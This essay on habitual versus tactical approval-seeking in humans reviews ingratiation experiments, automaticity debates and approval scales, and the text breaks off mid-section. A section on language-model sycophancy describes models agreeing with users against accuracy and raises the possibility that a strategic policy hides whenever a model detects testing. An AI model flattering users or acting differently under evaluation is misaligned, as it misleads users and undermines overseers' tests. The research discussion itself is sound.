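# Habit and tactic in human approval-seeking, and how far the comparison with language models holds

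## The difference between habitual and tactical approval-seeking

Approval-seeking is behaviour that tends to win another person's liking or good opinion, whatever process in the person produces it. Examples include flattery, agreement, small favours and careful self-presentation. Psychologists have studied it experimentally since the middle of the twentieth century, and their findings support two accounts. People may please others out of habit, with little thought of what they will get, or they may do it in order to get something. Both accounts are right some of the time, but it is hard to tell when each applies.

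Suppose a manager presents a weak plan and an employee calls it excellent. She may do so out of habit. She has praised managers' ideas for years, and now does it automatically when a manager looks up for a reaction. Her praise may instead be a more finely tuned response to past reward. This manager responded well to praise when presenting to superiors and badly in one-to-one meetings, where the manager wanted criticism, and the employee has gradually adjusted her behaviour to match without ever thinking about why. A third possibility is that she wants a promotion and praises the plan because she believes the manager promotes supporters.

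A response tuned by reward is hard to distinguish from a tactic. A crude habit is easier to recognise because it occurs at the wrong moments, as when someone praises a manager's idea just after the manager has disowned it. A response that has become sensitive to enough differences between situations rarely occurs at the wrong moment. It occurs in front of superiors but not in private, and more often with managers who warm to praise. An observer would probably call that strategy, although it need not involve a plan. Even plain habits can be selective. Drummond and Niv (2024) call them "exquisitely context dependent" and point out that a person can walk home out of habit and still turn left at the correct intersection. So selective flattery alone is weak evidence that someone is calculating.

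### Habit, reward learning and tactic

A habit is a response that past repetition or reward has tied to a cue, and that the cue triggers regardless of what the response will now achieve. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface*, list places, preceding actions and particular people among the cues. In their example, a person buys a newspaper with coffee each morning, at first because she wants the news or wants to waste some time. After enough mornings, seeing the barista is enough to make her buy the paper, even without the original purpose. In the diary studies they review, about 45% of the behaviours people recorded were ones they tended to repeat in the same place almost every day.

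People can serve as cues, which matters a good deal here because the person whose approval is at stake is usually present. Leary and Kowalski's (1990) review *Impression Management* describes employees who, without noticing, tuck in their shirts, rake a hand through their hair and smile as they enter the boss's office. Parents build such responses in their children deliberately. Princeton Insights' *The false duality of habitual versus goal-directed behavior* gives "please" and "thank you" as examples of good behaviour that becomes habit through repetition.

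Reward learning means adjusting behaviour by trial and error to the rewards received. It can happen without planning, and psychologists call the unplanned form model-free reinforcement learning, since the learner needs no model of how actions lead to results. In its simplest version the learner keeps a running value V for each action in each situation and, after receiving a reward r, updates it:

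V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Suppose α = 0.2 and a manager's pleasure counts as a reward of 1. The value of praising the manager in front of superiors starts at 0, rises to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.49 over the first three successes, and reaches about 0.89 after ten. Praise in one-to-one meetings brings no reward and its value stays at 0, so the employee comes to flatter the manager only in front of superiors. If the manager then loses all influence over her career, a planner who hears the news can stop at once, but the stored value is still 0.89 and will fall only as praise goes unrewarded.

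Researchers disagree about whether to call this process habit. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) distinguishes habit in the classic sense, which links a cue directly to a response, from model-free learning, which stores how much reward an action has brought. Both rely on past experience. The paper surveys a study by Hackel and colleagues, which found that people returned to partners who had rewarded them in the past more than their current knowledge of the partners' value would explain. They also came to like those partners more. Attachment to a source of reward can therefore outlast the reasons for it, which could explain why an employee keeps pleasing a manager who has nothing left to offer.

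A tactic is an act chosen because the person expects it to bring a result she wants. It need not be dishonest. An employee is acting tactically if she sincerely admires a plan and says so today because the manager is deciding on salaries. The result need not be money or promotion either. Leary and Kowalski trace impression management to expected rewards and punishments in general, and its benefits, in their account, include higher self-esteem and progress towards becoming the kind of person one wants to be.

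Behaviour moves between these categories. Wood and Neal describe habits as typically the residue of past goals, so someone who now gives compliments by reflex may have calculated them ten years ago. People can also use habits as part of a tactic. The employee may decide before a meeting to be supportive and then rely on well-practised phrases.

### Four features of automatic behaviour

People often describe habitual flattery as automatic, and the word carries more than it seems to. Bargh (1994) broke automaticity into four features, which psychologists had tended to treat as a package:

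- lack of awareness: the person does not notice the act, or does not notice what is influencing it;
- lack of intention: no goal of doing it sets it off;
- little effort: it uses hardly any attention;
- poor control: the person cannot stop or change it when she wants to.

Moors (2016), in *Automaticity*, defines these ideas more precisely. On her account, a person controls a process when they have a goal about it and that goal brings about the desired state. An act is intentional when it is caused by a goal to engage in it. A person fails to control an act, in the everyday sense, when they have a goal of preventing or stopping it and that goal has no effect. These definitions give no logical reason for the features to occur together.

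Behaviour that takes little attention is often still intentional. Practised people type and drive with little attention, but they begin by intending to do so. In a chapter for the *Handbook of Social Psychology*, Wegner and Bargh describe a party guest who responds more or less mindlessly to a dull companion while working hard on a witty remark to impress someone nearby. Both the nodding and the remark may win approval, but the remark takes nearly all the effort, so whether the guest is behaving automatically depends on which of the two is meant.

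A response can also be intentional but uncontrollable. *The Mythical Number Two*, an article by David Melnikoff and John Bargh quoted in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*, illustrates this with the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The correct answer is five cents, but ten cents comes to mind first, and no experimenter has found a way to make people's first answer anything else. Ten cents comes to mind only when people are trying to solve the problem, so they intend to produce an answer but can't control which one comes first.

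The employee's compliment could have almost any mixture of these properties. She may want the meeting to go pleasantly, praise without effort, notice that she is doing it, and be able to stop if a colleague signals her to. Her praise would then be automatic in only one of the four respects, its effortlessness. Wegner and Bargh conclude that "automatic" describes processes that lack at least one feature of full conscious control. Effortless praise may therefore still be tactical, and people may be well aware of their habits.

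### The dispute over two kinds of mind

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argue in *The Insidious Number Two* that nobody has shown that awareness, intention, effort and control go together, and that there are good reasons to think the four are entirely uncorrelated. They reject the division, found in many psychological theories, of mental processes into two types, one fast, effortless and unconscious, the other slow, laborious and deliberate. If that division held, the problem of the flattering employee would be much easier, because any one feature of her behaviour would reveal the rest.

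Defenders of two-type theories reply that the critics have attacked a position few specialists still hold. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) had already objected to critics who treat all such theories as one. In the version they prefer, rapid autonomous processes supply a default response, which stands unless reasoning intervenes. Pennycook, Evans, Stanovich and two colleagues later added that such a theory needs only one defining difference between its types, and that other features need not correlate with it. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature has no predictive value if it correlates with nothing else, and quoted passages in which members of the group had written as though speed, effort and autonomy occurred together.

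Melnikoff and Bargh's strongest claim is that the features do not correlate at all, but the study of approval-seeking does not need a claim that strong. Moors concludes more mildly from her review that the evidence counts against *perfect* coherence among goals, attention and consciousness. This is enough to show that we cannot infer that a person wanted nothing from an act just because she did it without effort. The difference between habit and tactic still holds despite the criticism, because it concerns only whether the act depends on what the person expects it to bring.

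Some psychologists doubt that any behaviour passes that test for being a habit. In *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) argue that well-practised behaviour does respond to changes in the value of a goal and the chance of reaching it, but slowly, because people pay less attention to the consequences of routines. They suggest that when a routine persists long after its original purpose has gone, it has become attached to a different one. One of their examples is a professor who walks to an office door that he knows is closed for renovation. In Wood and Neal's theory, the familiar path triggers the familiar turn, whereas Kruglanski and Szumowska think an old goal of using that door has briefly overridden the new one.

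In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) object that nobody could refute this view in practice, because however many goals a researcher ruled out, there could always be another. They also cite an experiment in which cinema-goers with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate it even when it was stale and they reported disliking it, while people with weaker habits ate more fresh popcorn than stale. In a second study, the researchers handed out popcorn in a darkened meeting room during music videos, and everyone ate more of the fresh, including those with the strong cinema habit. Hunger and liking did not account for the difference.

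De Houwer (2019), in *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research*, explains why results like these do not settle the matter. Experimenters can show fairly easily that a stimulus affects behaviour by presenting or removing it, but it is much harder to show that no goal stands between the stimulus and the behaviour. De Houwer suggests that people may have valued eating popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues answer that such people would then have reported liking the stale popcorn more, which they did not. A later commentary, *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, maintains that Wood and colleagues dismiss goal-directed explanations too easily.

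Habit seems the more likely explanation for the popcorn, but approval-seeking is harder to explain because it serves so many purposes at once. An employee who keeps praising a manager after the manager has resigned may be doing so out of habit. She may just as easily want to avoid an awkward silence, think of herself as kind, or keep a useful reference. An experiment can remove one or two of these reasons, but rarely all of them.

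### Five ways to test for a tactic

Studies of approval-seeking rely mostly on five kinds of test. Each bears on a different part of the problem.

The most common test is to change the audience. Experimenters vary who is listening, or who will find out, and see whether the flattery changes. Edward Jones's experiments on ingratiation, for example, vary how much the listener has to give. If the flattery changes, it is sensitive to the audience, but the person may not be calculating, because the listener may simply be the cue for a habit. The test is more informative when the room and the people stay the same and only the participant's information differs, for instance when she learns that the listener has no say in her pay. Even then, a change could come from habit, because she may have learned from experience that praising powerless listeners brings little.

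A more direct test of tactics is to change the value of approval. It is modelled on the devaluation experiment, in which rats learn to press a lever for food and then eat until they are full. According to Princeton Insights, full rats press less after moderate training but keep pressing after long training. The human equivalent is to make a person's good opinion suddenly useless to the flatterer. If the flattery drops at once, before the flatterer has had a chance to learn from experience that it no longer helps, that is good evidence that an expectation was driving it. A gradual decline fits reward learning better. Flattery that persists fits habit, although some other goal may have taken over. The method also has a poor record with people. *Bad habits–good goals?* (2024) notes that habits are difficult to induce in human laboratory tasks, and places responses on a continuum between habitual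 and goal-directed control.

Choice experiments face the converse problem, that unplanned choices can look planned. In the two-stage task, a participant makes a first choice that usually leads to one screen and occasionally to another, where she may win a reward. If she wins after an unusual transition, a model-free learner, which only strengthens rewarded actions, would repeat the first choice, while a learner with a model of the task would switch, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the winning screen. But some model-free strategies exploit regularities in where rewards appear, and the choices they produce look planned even under fairly sophisticated analyses. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* calls the simple division between the two kinds of learning inadequate to explain behaviour on the task.

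Experimenters can also load attention, by asking people to hold a number in mind or to answer very fast. In an experiment that Wood and colleagues report, participants practised pressing particular keys in response to Phoenician letters, and then learned that the correct keys had changed. They picked up the new rule easily, but went back to the old keys under time pressure. Flattery that persists under load is efficient, meaning that it needs little attention, but it may be either a habit or a tactic that the person has rehearsed many times. If agreement *rises* under load, the natural reading is that agreeing is the default and candour takes effort. But distracted listeners may also agree because they believe what they heard. Wegner and Bargh describe an experiment in which participants saw statements followed by a label of true or false. When a distracting task appeared in place of the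 label, participants were more likely to remember false statements as true.

Asking people why they did something is easy but not very informative. W. W. Norton's *Automatic Versus Controlled Processing* describes a study in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They strongly favoured the last pair, and none of them gave its position as a reason. In the classic experiments on bystanders, participants knew that other people were present but denied that this had affected their willingness to help. So a person may know she has an audience without realising that it influences her. Denials of flattery are even weaker evidence, since admitting to it would spoil the effect. Confessions can also mislead. Wood and Neal argue that people infer goals from their own habits, so "I must have wanted him to like me" may be a guess made afterwards.

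The remaining method compares what people say in public with what they say in private. If an employee praises a plan aloud but rates it poorly on an anonymous form, her praise did not express her opinion. The gap reveals little about whether the praise was habit or tactic, because a habit triggered by the manager's presence would also stop when the manager leaves. If there is no gap, she may have meant the praise, or she may have talked herself into it. In a well-known experiment that Wegner and Bargh recount, people who were paid a dollar to tell someone that a boring task was interesting came to find it more interesting themselves. The method also depends on participants believing that their private answers are private.

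Wood and colleagues give most weight to studies that combine manipulations within one kind of behaviour, as the popcorn studies did. Stale popcorn changed what people with weak habits ate but didn't affect those with strong habits, who were affected by a change of room. A single process could not easily produce both results. To study flattery in the same way, a researcher would need to vary the audience and the stakes, and also know how practised each participant was at flattering.

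### Sycophancy in language models

In a language model, sycophancy is a tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy or candour. For example, a model might agree with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, but answer 6 when the question comes without the user's opinion. Part of the explanation is preference-based training, which adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Typically, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores well. If raters like agreement slightly more than correction, or miss some of the errors they agree with, this process rewards sycophancy along with helpfulness, even if nobody intends it. This history is similar enough to the employee's to raise the same question about its result. Training might have produced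 a crude tendency to echo the user, a learned response to signs of what the user wants, or something that works out which answer will please. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that models carry different internal signals for agreeing with a false claim and agreeing with a true one, and took this to support the view of sycophancy as "an induced policy, not just an echo bias". Such a policy could still be a learned response without any planning. The difference matters for testing, because testers should be able to find a reflex by presenting its cue, while a strategy could disappear whenever the model has some indication that it is being tested.

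## Ingratiation experiments on flattery and agreement

The psychologists who first studied flattery in the laboratory considered it a tactic. Edward Jones, the American social psychologist who began this research, defined ingratiation in 1964 as "a class of strategic behaviors illicitly designed to influence a particular other person" about how attractive one's own qualities are. Hamilton (1983), in *Observers' Perceptions of Ingratiation Strategies and Context*, quotes this definition and suggests that an ordinary person would probably illustrate it with a grovelling subordinate who wants more status or pay. In 1973, however, Jones and Camille Wortman wrote that people rarely plan their ingratiation. The experiments lend some support to both claims.

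### Jones's definition and the four tactics

Without the word "illicitly", the definition would cover nearly all friendly behaviour. According to Tulips (1977), in *The Construction and Maintenance of Social Self-Presentation in Ingratiation Encounters*, Jones also defined ingratiation more broadly, as any behaviour designed to make a person more attractive to someone else, but recognised that this included too much. It would include a dinner guest who tells a good story because he wants the company to like him, which nobody minds, whereas an ingratiator wants more than the occasion normally allows and hides the fact.

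Jones explained this hidden aim with the theories of social interaction current at the time. Erving Goffman held that people in conversation tacitly agree to protect each other's dignity. The ingratiator appears to keep to this agreement while using it to gain something later. George Homans held that people expect rewards in proportion to what they give up in an exchange and what they bring to it, so an ingratiator can gain by exaggerating either. Tulips gives two examples: a student who tells his tutor that he wrote an essay under heavy pressure from other work, and a social climber who invents an aristocratic ancestor. In Jones's own, subtler example, an executive makes himself such amusing company that his manager's decisions about him are no longer only about work.

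The four usual tactics are flattery, agreement, self-presentation and favours. Self-presentation is the most varied, because an ingratiator can boast or be modest, and modesty may flatter the listener by implying that he has the qualities the speaker disclaims. Self-presentation can also be truthful. A textbook chapter, *Self-Presentation* (2013), quotes Jones's later view that it is mostly a matter of what people choose to disclose or leave out, and of "emphasis and timing". For example, an employee might truthfully mention her weekend work just before her salary review.

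Jones proposed that whether people ingratiate themselves depends on the incentive, the chance of success, and whether they regard the behaviour as legitimate. The incentive includes how much they want the benefit and whether anyone else could supply it. Legitimacy can depend on the circumstances. A captive who flatters his captors to save his life, for example, is unlikely to reproach himself later for insincerity. Tulips objects that legitimacy is not a separate factor, since moral discomfort is a drawback to subtract from the benefit. On either version, ingratiation should rise and fall with what people expect to get from it, which experimenters can test.

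### Experiments on status and supervisors

In one of the earliest experiments, in 1962, Jones, Kenneth Gergen and Keith Davis had a male graduate student interview women. They told some of the women to be completely honest and others to impress him. As one would expect, those trying to impress him described themselves more favourably. On its own, this result suggests that people seek approval simply by praising themselves.

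For *Tactics of Ingratiation Among Leaders and Subordinates in a Status Hierarchy*, Jones, Gergen and Jones (1963) paired higher- and lower-status students in a naval training programme, where everyone knew who ranked above whom. Each man described himself to his partner without first seeing the partner's self-description. The experimenters told some of the men to get on well with their partners, but gave a control group no such instruction. They also knew which qualities each man considered important.

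Lower-status men trying to please a superior described themselves less favourably than the controls did, but only on qualities they considered important. Higher-status men trying to please a subordinate also became more modest, but mainly on qualities they considered unimportant. Jones and his co-workers interpreted the subordinates' modesty as indirect praise, since a cadet who plays down his own competence at something that matters in the navy makes his superior's look greater by comparison. The superiors' modesty instead made them more approachable without weakening the authority their rank rests on, as when a senior man admits to being bad at small talk.

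Modesty depended on the task as well as on rank, however. Gergen and Taylor (1969), in *Social Expectancy And Self-Presentation In A Status Hierarchy*, gave some pairs a task that called for productivity and others a task whose main goal was solidarity. When participants had no information about their partner's expectations of them, lower-status men presented themselves more positively in the productivity groups and more modestly in the solidarity groups. The higher-status men did not change. People with less power apparently pay closer attention to what a situation rewards, because they have more to gain from it.

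A 1965 experiment by Jones, Gergen, Peter Gumpert and John Thibaut, *Some Conditions Affecting the Use of Ingratiation to Influence Performance Evaluation*, bears most directly on agreement. Participants worked for a supervisor who judged their answers on a task with no obvious standard of correctness. Some learned that he would judge their answers as they came in, and others that he had settled on the right answers beforehand and so could not be swayed. The experimenters also varied whether he seemed to value cooperation and getting along or to care about output. Participants then learned his opinions on various subjects and gave their own.

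They agreed with him most when he was open to influence and valued getting along. If he had already fixed the answers, agreement could not improve their results, and if he cared only about output, agreement was unlikely to impress him. The unclear task also mattered. Jones and his colleagues reasoned that workers who can't meet a supervisor's standards, or can't tell what they are, will try to influence the supervisor by means other than their work, and Hamilton reports that participants in that position did ingratiate more.

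### Evidence for tactics, and its limits

A crude habit of agreeing with superiors would have produced much the same agreement with every version of the supervisor, since he held the same position in all of them. The versions differed mainly in what participants knew about how he judged and what he valued. Each participant met only one version, so they must have known before the session, rather than learned during it by trial and error, when agreement would help. The simplest explanation is that they considered what agreement would bring and acted accordingly.

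Reward learning can explain the same pattern, because people bring years of experience into the laboratory. Being agreeable to teachers has helped a student only when they had not yet marked his essay. He has also met sociable adults who warmed to agreement and brisk ones who ignored it. With that history, he could behave as Jones's participants did without thinking about the supervisor's verdict.

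The small rewards give this explanation some support. Hamilton notes that experimenters had offered ingratiators only one to three dollars, or a little course credit, and had never tested how the attractiveness of the reward affects ingratiation. Hamilton concludes that people must be widely sensitive to cues for ingratiation if so little can set it off. But careful calculation seems a strange response to a possible gain of a dollar. Well-practised responses take almost no effort, so they would be more likely at such low stakes.

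Separating the two explanations requires a situation that participants have never met. Economists have come close by charging people to change their stated opinions. In their experiment, one person divided unequal payments among workers after seeing their task performance and their opinions on various topics. In some versions, the workers could change their stated opinions after learning the paymaster's. Paymasters rewarded agreement, though less when everybody knew that opinions could be strategic. Workers ingratiated less when they had to pay to change their opinion. Hardly anyone has paid to change an opinion before, so an estimate of costs and benefits explains this drop more easily than values stored from earlier life do. In another version, chance alone decided the payments. Workers could not earn more by moving towards the paymaster's opinion, so this version measured how much people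 conform for other reasons.

The naval experiment has a different limitation, which is that the experimenters gave the participants their goal. The results show that the men knew how to please people of different ranks when they tried, but not how often they would have tried on their own. The 1965 experiment is better in this respect because the participants' motive came from the supervisor's power over their results.

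Strategic accounts also risk explaining too much. They fit boasting when the group values output and modesty when it values solidarity. Gergen and Barbara Wishnov predicted in 1965 that people who expected to meet a partner again would avoid admitting weaknesses, to protect their position. The participants became more modest instead. Tulips offers a reasonable explanation, that a partner who sticks around can find out whether a boast is true, but this second strategic explanation replaced the first after the results were in. Studies in which researchers predicted who would agree with whom, and when, deserve more weight than those in which they worked out the strategy afterwards.

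### The ingratiator's dilemma

People have the most reason to flatter those they depend on, who are also the most likely to suspect their motives. Jones called this the ingratiator's dilemma. An employee whose promotion depends entirely on one manager has a strong motive to praise him, but the manager and any onlookers know this.

A failed attempt leaves the flatterer worse off than silence would have done. In a passage that Hamilton quotes, Jones wrote that the transparent flatterer "loses ground and suffers from the attempt", since most people can respond with hostility, mistrust or avoidance. A simple formula shows how these considerations combine. Let B be the benefit if a compliment pleases, C the cost if it backfires, and p the chance that it pleases. The expected value of the compliment is then:

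E = pB − (1 − p)C

Suppose the employee depends moderately on her manager, with B = 10, C = 5 and p = 0.6. The compliment is worth 6 − 2 = 4, so she should make it. Now suppose he gains complete control over her career. He can reward or hurt her twice as much, so B = 20 and C = 10, but he has also become more suspicious, and p falls to 0.3. The compliment is now worth 6 − 7 = −1. Although she needs his good opinion twice as much as before, she should no longer flatter him, at least not openly.

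In 1969, Lloyd Stires and Jones tested whether people notice this. An interviewer's stated preference decided whether each participant got a well-paid job as an assistant or a badly paid one as a clerical helper. Some participants believed that he knew this, while others believed that he thought a coin toss would decide. Participants described themselves more modestly when they believed he knew. Tulips explains that a person who knows he has power watches for self-praise, so the ingratiator turns to something less obvious.

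This is probably the best evidence of expectation among the early experiments. The interviewer had the same power in both versions, and the participants wanted the same job. Only their beliefs about what he believed differed. Few people have depended on someone who controlled their pay but didn't know it, so the participants could not have learned from direct experience how to treat him. They could still have learned something more general, such as that boasting puts off people who seem to be on their guard. But the broader the lesson, the more it resembles the knowledge a planner would use.

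People are worse at seeing through flattery aimed at them than the dilemma implies. In her encyclopedia article *Ingratiation*, the psychologist Roos Vonk writes that observers quickly notice when a subordinate flatters a superior, because the subordinate's dependence alerts them to a motive, whereas the person being flattered is less suspicious. Jones and three colleagues had reported in 1967 that bystanders were more sensitive to insincerity than targets were. The obvious reason is vanity, since a manager who hears that his plan is excellent would rather believe the praise than suspect a motive.

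Jones thought the flatterer may be no clearer than the target about what is happening. He called the result an "autistic conspiracy", using "autistic" in an old sense that meant absorbed in one's own wishes. Vonk describes it as an exchange between someone who wants something and someone who enjoys the praise, in which both feel they are getting along well and neither has much reason to look more closely. If that is right, a flatterer who doesn't notice his own motive can escape the dilemma without cunning, because he gives fewer signs of that motive.

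Bystanders judge the target of flattery as well as the flatterer. Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2024) argue in *Too Naïve to Lead* that leaders who are seen rewarding flatterers risk appearing naïve. A leader who cares about her reputation therefore has reason to be cool towards praise in public even if she enjoys it, and an employee who understands this will save the compliment for a private conversation. An employee whose compliments have simply drawn more smiles in private than in meetings will end up doing the same out of habit.

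### How well ingratiation works

Gordon (1996) combined the results of 69 studies in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*. Ingratiation had a small positive effect on evaluations of the ingratiator's performance and a significantly stronger one on how much people liked him. Both effects varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether it was aimed at a superior, a subordinate or an equal. Whether the person judging was the target or an onlooker also mattered, as expected from the research on bystanders.

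The difference between liking and performance ratings also appears in an experiment by Debra Godfrey, Jones and Charles Lord, *Self-Promotion Is Not Ingratiating* (1986). Fifty pairs of Princeton students who did not know each other had two 20-minute videotaped conversations a week apart. Before the second, the experimenters told one member of each pair to make the partner either like him or think him very competent. On a ten-point scale, partners' ratings of those who tried to be likeable rose from 6.55 to 7.35 for likeability and hardly changed for competence. Ratings of those who tried to seem competent rose only from 5.05 to 5.25 for competence and fell from 5.85 to 5.15 for likeability.

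In some jobs, people earn more when customers like them. For *Ingratiation and Gratuity* (2007), John Seiter had two waitresses in Utah compliment some customers, but not others, on their choice of dish. Across 94 parties of two, tips averaged 18.94% of the bill after a compliment and 16.41% without one, a difference of about $1.27 on a $50 bill.

These waitresses were following instructions, but a waitress could learn the same habit without ever thinking about it. If she happens to praise some customers' choices and not others', the praise will be followed by slightly larger tips, and over hundreds of tables she could come to praise most people. Tips vary for so many other reasons that she might never notice the connection. Reward learning should also favour seeking to be liked over seeking promotion, because a pleased face follows a compliment within a second, whereas a performance review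 comes months later and depends mostly on other things. An employee trained only by immediate reactions would become good at getting people to like her, the outcome for which Gordon found the larger effect. She might do little for her career, and a competent strategist would presumably have noticed that.

### Strategy without planning

Jones and Wortman wrote in 1973 that ingratiating overtures are "rarely the result of conscious or deliberate tactical planning". Chevallier, Molesworth and Happé quote this with approval in *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* (2012), a study of flattery among adolescents with and without autism. They describe ingratiation as a natural, spontaneous tendency to try, not necessarily consciously, to improve one's image in front of others. Neither statement implies that people would behave the same way if they had nothing to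 gain.

An act can depend on an expected result without being planned. An employee may praise a manager because she expects it to make a meeting go better, and stop as soon as she hears that someone else is running the meeting, without ever thinking of the praise as a strategy. Her praise is then tactical, and Jones and Wortman's account also fits it.

So "strategic" in the 1964 definition is compatible with the later remark. "Illicitly" is harder to reconcile with it, since hiding an aim normally requires knowing that one has it. Jones seems to have seen the difficulty, because he argued that people can often convince themselves that they are not ingratiating. Vonk counts an act as ingratiation only if someone does it in order to be liked. Helping a friend study for an exam qualifies if one wants to borrow his car, but not if one is simply being helpful. Yet she also says that many instances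 of ingratiation are unconscious. Her definition therefore depends on a motive that the person may be unable to report, so researchers have to infer it from behaviour.

Some behavioural evidence suggests that people ingratiate themselves by default, without special prompting. In 1972, David Schneider and Andrew Eustis repeated an earlier experiment, telling some participants to ingratiate themselves with a partner who either bragged or was modest. Participants presented themselves more positively to the braggart, but those told to ingratiate did not differ significantly from those who were not. Tulips infers that people often try to be liked in ordinary interactions, even when they have no particular reason to, and warns that "neutral" control groups may therefore already contain a lot of ingratiation. Experiments like the naval one would then underestimate it. The null result does not show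 whether the controls matched their partners out of habit or had adopted on their own the goal that the experimenters gave the others.

Leary and Kowalski's account allows habit and tactic to work together. They separate the motive to make an impression from the construction of the impression, which is the choice of what to say and do. They also argue that people mostly monitor how others regard them without conscious attention, and notice only when a reaction is unusually good or bad. A person might therefore want something specific from a meeting but leave the details to routines she has used for years. Or the routines might run by themselves until her manager's frown makes her think about what she is doing.

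Sidney Jourard, an early researcher on self-disclosure, thought that these routines began in childhood. *Effects of the Reciprocity of Self-Disclosure Upon Attribution of Attractive Qualities* (Fisher, 1982) summarizes his view that adults reward children for censoring what they say and for projecting an image the children assume will please, and that the children overlearn this behavior. This is in effect a theory of reward learning, but Jourard used the language of tactics to describe the result, calling it selling oneself for popularity and promotion. Research on when children start to flatter, and whom they flatter, tests the idea better than adults' memories could.

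Some adults do know when they are ingratiating themselves, and it bothers them. In *When and How Ingratiation Boosts Coworker-Directed Cooperative Behavior*, Chen and Cui (2026) surveyed 272 employees in China three times, a week apart. Those who reported more ingratiation in the first survey reported more moral rumination in the second, meaning they kept wondering whether their behaviour was ethical. Those who ruminated more also reported more cooperation with co-workers in the third. The association was stronger among people who considered being moral central to their identity.

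The survey's questions limit what it can show about awareness. In one item measuring ingratiation, employees rated how often they praise their supervisor "so that he/she thinks I am a good person". Someone who praises her supervisor every day without a purpose in mind would have to answer "never". An item on rumination likewise referred to the morality of "my ingratiation behaviors", a description few habitual flatterers would accept. Chen and Cui found people who flatter knowingly and worry about it, but such a questionnaire does not show how many others flatter without knowing it.

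Observers expect people to flatter when they have something to gain. Hamilton had students read a conversation in which someone flattered the other person, agreed with them or promoted himself. Before the conversation, students read about one of two situations. In one, a subordinate depended on a powerful superior who was open to influence, which invited ingratiation. The other did not invite it. The conversations made more sense to students when the situation invited ingratiation. Students found flattery the least coherent of the three tactics and, to Hamilton's surprise, self-promotion the most coherent. Observers may therefore be quick to see a tactic wherever there is a motive for one, which would lead them to mistake a habitual flatterer's praise of her boss for a tactic.

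### When the flatterer comes to believe it

Flattery works better when the flatterer means it, and people can bring themselves to mean it more. In *Psyched-Up to Suck-Up* (2016), James Westphal and Guy Shani studied corporate leaders who wanted seats on other companies' boards and needed fellow directors to recommend them. Before meeting a colleague they hoped to ingratiate themselves with, some leaders focused on what they had in common with that person and avoided thinking about their differences. This made them like the colleague more, their compliments and agreement seemed more sincere, and they were more likely to get the recommendation. The technique mattered especially when the colleague differed from them in an obvious way, such as race or gender.

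The directors had found a way round the ingratiator's dilemma by bringing what they thought closer to what they would say. This left a smaller gap between the two for a suspicious listener to detect. Jones's autistic conspiracy required a flatterer who didn't notice his own motive, but these directors could be clear about theirs and still be sincere by the time they spoke.

Speakers can also come to believe flattery they never intended to believe. In Tory Higgins and William Rholes's *"Saying Is Believing"* (1978), students read a description of a man that included good, bad and ambiguous details. They then described him to a listener who they believed either liked or disliked him. The students slanted their messages to suit the listener, so the same man might sound confident to a listener who liked him and conceited to one who did not. Afterwards, their own impressions of the man and their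 memories of what they had read had shifted in the direction of their messages. Students who knew the listener's attitude but never wrote a message showed no such shift, so knowing what would please the listener was not enough to change their minds.

Nobody in this experiment had much to gain from the listener, so the slant may have been ordinary politeness, closer to habit than to ingratiation in Jones's sense. Later work suggests that flattery for profit often doesn't have the same effect. Gerald Echterhoff, Higgins and two colleagues (2008), in *How Communication Goals Determine When Audience Tuning Biases Memory*, compared people who adapted their messages to reach a common understanding with the listener and people who did so for other purposes, such as earning money. The second group slanted their messages at least as much, but their memories did not shift to match. It seems that people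 can flatter purely for gain without changing their real opinion, and that they risk believing their own compliments when they want to see things as the listener does.

*Self-Presentation* argues that people are an audience for their own behaviour, and that in trying to convince others they have some quality, they often convince themselves. An employee who praises her manager's judgement for long enough may come to think highly of it. She will then praise it because she believes what she says, though her public behaviour may look the same as before.

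In the directors' case, planned sincerity begins as a tactic, but the compliment it leads to may be neither a tactic nor a habit. A director thinks about the interests he shares with a colleague in order to get a board seat, and he would not bother if he heard that morning that the colleague no longer had a say. But suppose he hears the news after preparing, on his way into the meeting. By then he likes the colleague more, and he may well pay the compliment anyway. It is then not a tactic, because it no longer depends on the board seat, and not a habit, because it expresses an opinion he formed an hour ago. The choice between habit and tactic leaves out people who say something because they believe it, including when a tactic produced the belief.

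A director who prepares this way for twenty years might come to think of common ground whenever he sees a colleague's name in his diary. The preparation would then be a habit, and the compliments that followed would still be sincere.

Vonk's criterion is hard to apply to such cases, because the director's motive for preparing differs from his motive for speaking. The tests researchers use can also miss the tactic. Comparing his public praise with his private opinion would show no difference, and changing the value of the colleague's approval would have an effect only if the experimenter did it early enough to influence his preparation. An investigator who observed only the meeting would see a sincere compliment, and would need to know how the director had spent the previous hour to learn that it was part of a plan.

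## The need for approval and the scales that measure it

The ingratiation experiments changed the situation and recorded how people responded. They revealed less about differences between people, although some flatter when they have almost nothing to gain and others can hardly bring themselves to do it. One lasting difference of this kind is the need for approval, which is how much a person wants others to think well of them. Psychologists cannot measure it just by asking, since a person who badly wants a good opinion may not want to admit it. In 1960 the American psychologists Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe measured it indirectly, with a questionnaire on which people could claim virtues that hardly anyone has, and counted how many each person claimed.

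### Statements too good to be true

Test designers already knew about socially desirable responding, the tendency to describe oneself more favourably than the facts warrant. In the 1950s a popular measure of it was Allen Edwards's scale, which took its items from a clinical test of mental disturbance, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory. In *A New Scale of Social Desirability Independent of Psychopathology*, Crowne and Marlowe (1960) pointed out that a high score on Edwards's scale might mean only that a student was healthy. Students earned points for denying that their sleep was fitful or that they worried a lot about possible misfortunes, but most students do sleep well.

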